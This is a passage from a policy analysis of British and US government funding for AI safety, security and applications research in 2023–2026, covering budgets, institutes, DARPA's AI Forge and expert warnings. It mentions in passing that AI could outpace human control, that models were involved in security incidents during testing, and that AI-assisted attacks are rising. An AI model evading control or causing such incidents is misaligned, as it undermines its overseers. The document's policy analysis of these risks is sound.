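The word "only" goes too far, because AI use among British firms with at least ten employees had nearly tripled in under three years without the new programmes. The claim about adoption is also weak, because firms cite skills and a lack of need more than safety. But a successful attack on the electricity grid would stop work even at firms that had never worried about AI, and adoption surveys don't measure that danger.

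AI-assisted attacks appear to be increasing. At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that organisations had reported more of them to the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He also saw evidence of AI in an attack on the work and pensions ministry, according to The Straits Times (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Some of the rise in reports may come from victims getting better at recognising such attacks.

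The Treasury cited OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to yearly productivity growth over the next decade. In an economy of about £3 trillion, 0.4 points would mean about £12 billion more output after one year. The security items would pay for themselves if they protected about 3.5 per cent of that gain. That is a small share, but the Treasury did not publish an estimate of how much they would protect. The calculation also does not show how to divide the £415 million. Most of the economic argument is about attacks on infrastructure, so it supports cyber defence more directly than alignment research.

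### The institute's letter

On 29 November the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent a more worrying assessment in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read parts of it aloud at the hearing. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they "remain highly uncertain". According to The Straits Times, the institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

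The institute benefits when ministers take AI risks seriously, because they fund it. But it had already received the £120 million when it sent the letter, and its directors stressed how little they knew. The government could not have bought such advice at short notice. This is an argument for a permanent institute, and counting its published papers would not measure this benefit.

If the directors are right, Britain needs more alignment research and may have less time to do it. The institute might therefore do better to fund shorter projects and let grant-holders use AI agents for experiments, as Wen and colleagues did for about $18,000. It could also pay for containment and monitoring, which might help even if alignment research fails.

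Burnham responded with four principles for international discussion during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. People should stay in control of AI, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good. None is a spending commitment, but independent checks would need more trained examiners and better tests, which a research budget can fund.

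### Critics who want more regulation or more growth

Some critics of the government's approach think research is the wrong way to pursue AI safety. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asks whether the institute is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow. The institute tests powerful models before release, but it relies on companies' cooperation. It has no general legal power to stop a release, and finding a danger is much less useful if a company can ignore the result.

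Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, unintentionally strengthened this criticism in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He compared the institute with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Britain now has the opposite problem, with more than 100 technical experts and no general law on advanced AI for them to enforce. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". If he does, money spent on the institute should achieve more, because companies would have to act on its findings.

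Those who want more growth object to Britain's dependence on foreign technology. Daws (2026), in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*, reports that the council, which advises the government, warned that Britain could become a high-value customer for other people's AI without urgent action. Narayan largely agrees, and has said that Britain can't rely entirely on technology built overseas. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the government's plan for national control of AI at £1.1 billion.

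The advisers' worry is reasonable, but moving money from safety would do little to address it. The institute's £120 million is less than 0.1 per cent of what investors put into American AI companies in 2025, so it could not fund a British rival. It might achieve more in a narrow field such as chip design, where the October package provides only £18 million. Britain also benefits from buying AI, since its hospitals and firms can use American models without paying to develop them. The strongest reason for national control is that a foreign supplier or government might one day cut off access, which is as much a security argument as an economic one.

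The two groups of critics want some of the same things. Tarek Nseir, co-founder of the consultancy Valliance, welcomed the Budget's focus on safety but told Koopman that businesses needed clearer guidance. Clear rules could make AI safer and save firms the cost of guessing what the law requires. Writing them would cost far less than either research programme.

### What one country's record can show

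Britain's record is good evidence that a government can pursue growth without abandoning safety research. The Alignment Project began six months after the growth-led Action Plan, and the institute received its extra £120 million under a chancellor who also promised AI-enabled growth. The record also shows that labels can be a poor guide to spending. Anyone judging by the institute's name alone would have expected alignment research to shrink in 2025, when the institute was about to start its largest grant programme.

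The reasons for each change are less certain. Before the October package, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That suggests that accidents lead to more funding. But Britain also had a new prime minister and a new chancellor, and was preparing for its G20 presidency, so the government might have provided the money anyway.

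The record also cannot show whether the split was right. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Britain had spent the institute's money on screening trials instead. Most of the programmes are too recent to have results, and if a safety method discovered in London prevented an accident in California, British statistics would not record the benefit.

The government could learn more from the Alignment Project's files. Researchers could spend several years following the 60 funded teams and the 41 that were shortlisted but not funded. Counting how many of the 41 went ahead with other money would give a rough measure of crowding out. Independent experts could also compare work from the lowest-ranked winning proposals and the highest-ranked losing ones, without knowing which had been funded. If the work was of similar value, the grants at the margin achieved little. The result would be imprecise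 because so few proposals were near the cut-off, but UKRI could run the same comparison on its much larger applied programmes to see where the next pound would do more.

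## United States federal AI research, 2023 to 2026

American officials changed their stated reason for AI research from managing risks in 2023 to winning a race in 2025, a sharper change than British officials made. Safety research continued under names such as security, reliability and standards, but people outside government can trace little money going to it.

### From managing risks to winning a race

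In May 2023 the Biden administration's Executive Office of the President published the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*. The office wrote that the country "must first work to manage" AI's risks in order to seize its opportunities. Two of the plan's nine strategies were to make AI systems safe and secure and to address their ethical, legal and social effects.

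The administration listed ten lines of work under the plan's opening strategy, including more capable robots, better hardware and general-purpose AI. Most of the ten are capability research, so the word "first" didn't mean that safety research would get most of the money. ITIF later complained that the plan's nine strategies were too concerned with risk, but that criticism fits the plan's tone better than its contents.

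President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI and adopted a different aim. His administration's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a "race to achieve global dominance". The *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July, says America must have the world's most powerful AI systems and lead in applying them. It calls for investment in new kinds of AI, automated laboratories and very large scientific datasets. The administration also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. As in Britain, people who worry most about present harms lost official support.

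Yet the Action Plan has a section on interpretability, control and robustness. The administration reasoned that engineers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, so they struggle to predict its behaviour, which makes it hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. It asked the defence research agency, DARPA, to start a programme on all three subjects with NSF and the federal AI centre. It also promised to make these subjects priorities in a new national research plan.

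On this reasoning, safety research is a way to get more use out of AI. That is a good argument for research on reliability, because a pilot or a surgeon needs to know when a system is likely to fail, but a weaker one for research that might end in advice to wait. If a team found that a new model would help amateurs make a pathogen and that no safeguard worked, a government that wanted to manage risks first would call the finding a success, while one that wanted to win a race would have a reason to resent it. The Action Plan does, however, include measures on biosecurity.

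### Research memos and a missing plan

The White House regularly tells agencies which research to favour in their budget requests. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, Russell Vought, the budget director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, put AI and quantum computing at the top in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (2025). According to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities*, they named four main subjects for AI research: new model designs, methods that need less data, the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems, and resistance to attack. Two of the four are safety research, but the list, like UKRI's six priorities, allows almost any division of the money.

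In *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, Kratsios and Vought (2026) told agencies to treat the Genesis Mission as a central priority for fiscal 2028. Trump launched the mission in November 2025 to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

Kratsios and Vought also gave agencies a test for crowding out that resembles the one CNAS proposed. Agencies should favour AI work that industry is unlikely to do by itself, and those that want much more late-stage development must explain why it wouldn't happen without federal support. Genesis is therefore meant to produce shared scientific models and data instead of competing where private capital is "already abundant". Kratsios and Vought also want agencies to reward scientists for sharing the results of failed experiments, which researchers routinely abandon because nobody pays them to organise the records.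 AlphaFold relied on a public archive, which suggests that such data could be valuable. Much interpretability research would also pass this test, so a government that puts applications first can still have its own reasons to fund safety research.

As of 20 August 2026, 13 months after the administration promised a new national research plan, the White House science office had not published it (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). The office had just published the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) to meet a separate legal requirement, but that strategy leaves budget priorities to the July memo. The delay matters because a memo covers one budget year, while the national plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023 each stood for several, and a university deciding whether to hire an interpretability specialist would like to know which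 research the government will prioritize in 2030.

### DARPA's AI Forge

DARPA did announce its programme on 1 June, jointly with NSF and in collaboration with the federal AI centre (*AI Forge*, 2026). Staff from AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on 15 research problems in interpretability, control and robustness. University teams will work on these problems with access to the companies' models and computing power. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026), Matthew Marge, who runs the programme, offered projects worth $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year, and invited universities to describe what they could do.

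DARPA says the programme fills a gap in the market, because many problems that matter for national security have no immediate commercial use. NSF's *AI Forge* adds that the research can speed up adoption by industry as well as by government. Both claims can be true if no single company would gain enough from the research to cover its cost. Otherwise they seem to conflict, because companies would normally pay for research that helped them sell more.

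The content goes beyond ordinary product testing under a new name. For its second round, the programme added a fourth subject, assurance. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the website of the programme's research forum, lists the new questions, including how to control AI systems that do research by themselves and how to check scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise. These questions concern dangers similar to those that Britain's AI Security Institute described to the prime minister in November. A search of American budgets for "alignment" would probably miss this work.

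In August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. The programme was two months old and could hardly have finished any research, but more than a year had passed since the Action Plan. DARPA announced a price range for each project but no total, so the programme's scale is unclear. Twenty projects would cost between $15 million and $60 million, while Britain's Alignment Project raised about $35 million. Each project lasts one year, which is long enough to test a new monitor, but a method that needs several studies in sequence would depend on DARPA renewing the funding each time.

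DARPA also funds assurance through its CLARA programme, which combines machine learning with automated reasoning. In automated reasoning, software draws conclusions by explicit logical steps that people can check. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, the researchers will produce open-source software, and the possible uses include treatment decisions for patients with several conditions. The programme could therefore benefit hospitals as well as the army.

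### The federal AI centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST after the Bletchley summit. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), with "super intelligence" being the administration's preferred term for AI in general.

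The centre continued to test models after "safety" was dropped from its name. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which audits the plan up to 27 August 2026, lists published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary study with the British institute of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. All three models are Chinese. Buyers everywhere can use these results, but an American government loses nothing by publishing a foreign rival's faults. The harder test for a public evaluator is publishing bad news about a domestic company, as the centre did with a Claude model in 2024.

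By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes an organisation in disorder. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director.

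Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

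Supporters of the change think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will soften or hide findings the industry dislikes. No evidence has emerged that anyone altered a result. But Kratsios is also responsible for promoting American AI, so he has an interest in the test results, as a company does when its own product is tested. Requiring the centre to publish every evaluation within a fixed time, apart from classified details, would help protect its independence.

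Congress might write the centre into law. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would do so and give the centre a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but it wouldn't stop a White House from choosing the director or leaving the post empty.

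For fiscal 2026 Congress gave the centre up to $10 million. If a specialist costs an assumed $250,000 a year, that pays for 40 people and no computing. The full $10 million is also less than two hours' worth of OpenAI's computing commitments for the year. The centre can't repeat leading companies' experiments on this budget, so it has to rely on them for access and information.

Other agencies also test AI. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST service that uses its own data to grade models' performance in selected areas. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, plays a leading role in a new voluntary testing programme. The agency's deputy director would not say which companies had joined, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An intelligence agency may be the best place to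 study whether a model could help attack a power grid, but a hospital choosing a model can't use the results unless it can see them.

### Where the money went

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, recommended doubling non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. CSIS, a Washington think tank, puts spending at about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, when the target was $16 billion. Reaching $32 billion the next year would have required a nearly tenfold increase.

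The gap between the commission's target and actual funding shows that Congress didn't take the advice. It doesn't prove underfunding, though it is often cited as proof. The commission chose its figure before private investment reached today's scale, and public money achieves less where companies are already spending heavily. The target also covered all AI research, so a government could have met it without funding any more safety research.

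The largest recent funding promise is for applications. In July 2026 Kratsios told the House science committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI in science, including grants, datasets and research facilities. This sum is 500 times the federal centre's annual allocation. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that Kratsios expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027.

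At least part of the $5 billion therefore comes out of other research, so its value depends on what the agencies give up. They might gain by replacing some weak projects, but they might also cut general computer science. That would hurt safety research in particular, even if no official decided to cut it, because NSF pays for most of its work on trustworthy AI through general programmes.

Funding for applied research isn't secure either. Duke University's *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request* reports that Trump listed AI among his priorities but asked Congress to cut non-defence programmes by 10 per cent and the National Institutes of Health by 13 per cent. Congress can refuse. If it agrees, medical AI could lose more money than general enthusiasm for AI brings in, because the health department supplies more AI grant money than any other department.

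Even research money that Congress has approved may go unspent. AIP's *Science Policy This Week* (2026) reports that NSF committed $6.4 billion to research in fiscal 2026, down from $8.3 billion the year before, and ended the year with more than $1 billion unspent. It made 6,218 awards, compared with 10,937 two years earlier. NSF has two years to spend its research money, and a spokesman said it was saving funds for priorities in line with the administration's. The National Institutes of Health spent its whole budget for outside research. Noam Ross, who tracks federal grants, attributes such differences to the conditions that Congress attaches to each agency's money.

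The much larger figures cited for federal AI spending mostly describe purchases. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found new contracts mentioning AI worth up to $91.8 billion, of which the Defense Department holds 98.9 per cent. Agencies had committed only $7.2 billion of this by March 2026. These figures indicate how much AI the armed forces may buy, but very little about research on economic applications or safety.

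The table shows how far each of the main sums had got.

| Item | Sum | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's target for fiscal 2026 | $32 billion | Recommended in 2021 |
| Non-defence AI research, fiscal 2025 | About $3.3 billion | Invested |
| AI in science | $5 billion | Pledged from agencies' budgets |
| Federal AI centre, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Approved by Congress |
| Federal AI centre, House bill | $20 million a year | Passed by a committee |
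| Federal AI centre, Obernolte's amendment | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |
| AI Forge | $750,000 to $3 million or more per project | Total not announced |

### What a priority without a budget is worth

An American research priority must pass several stages before researchers receive any money, and it can fail at any of them. The White House names the priority, and an agency puts it in a budget request. Congress may authorise a programme, which sets a permitted level of spending, but it must also appropriate the money in a separate law. The agency must then award the money.

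Suppose the House bill became law, Congress had a 50 per cent chance of appropriating the full $20 million a year and otherwise appropriated nothing, and the centre spent 80 per cent of what it received. The authorisation would be worth an average of 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = $8 million a year. Both percentages are invented, but they show how an authorised $20 million can be worth less than an appropriated $10 million.

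The Wilson Center's audit shows the same weakness across the Action Plan. Of 103 recommendations, the administration had completed 7, partly carried out 54 and begun work on 9. The auditors could not verify the other 33 from public evidence. Agencies did best when they only had to publish a document, and worse when they needed money from Congress or cooperation from others. The audit counts all recommendations equally, so one that calls for a meeting counts as much as one that calls for a research programme.

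Being named a federal priority can help a subject get funded even when the priority has no budget of its own. The Action Plan named three safety subjects, and within a year DARPA and NSF had built AI Forge around those three. An official who wants to fund interpretability can point to the plan when colleagues object. This protection may soon matter more, because the administration has proposed letting political appointees choose which research proposals receive grants, a decision now made largely by expert reviewers. If that happens, funding will depend more on whether a subject is on the president's list. Interpretability is on the list and research on bias is unlikely to find a sponsor, though a future president could reverse both.

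### The comparison with Britain

Both governments kept some safety research by giving it a purpose that suited their new priorities. British ministers argued that AI can't grow the economy unless it can withstand attacks, and American officials argued that the armed forces can't use AI they don't understand. The American argument is easier to defend, because a military buyer can refuse an unpredictable system, whereas most British firms adopt AI without waiting for better safety research. But it is a weaker case for research that protects civilians or foreigners, and it leaves the choice of problems largely to defence officials and AI companies.

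Britain's central institute has about eight times the budget of America's, according to the Associated Press, or roughly 40 times as much per head of population. Jones's model implies the reverse, because a larger country has more lives to protect with the same research. America also has most of the leading laboratories within its jurisdiction. DARPA, NSF and the intelligence agencies may make up some of the difference, but the American centre had no permanent director in November 2026, when the British directors wrote to their prime minister.
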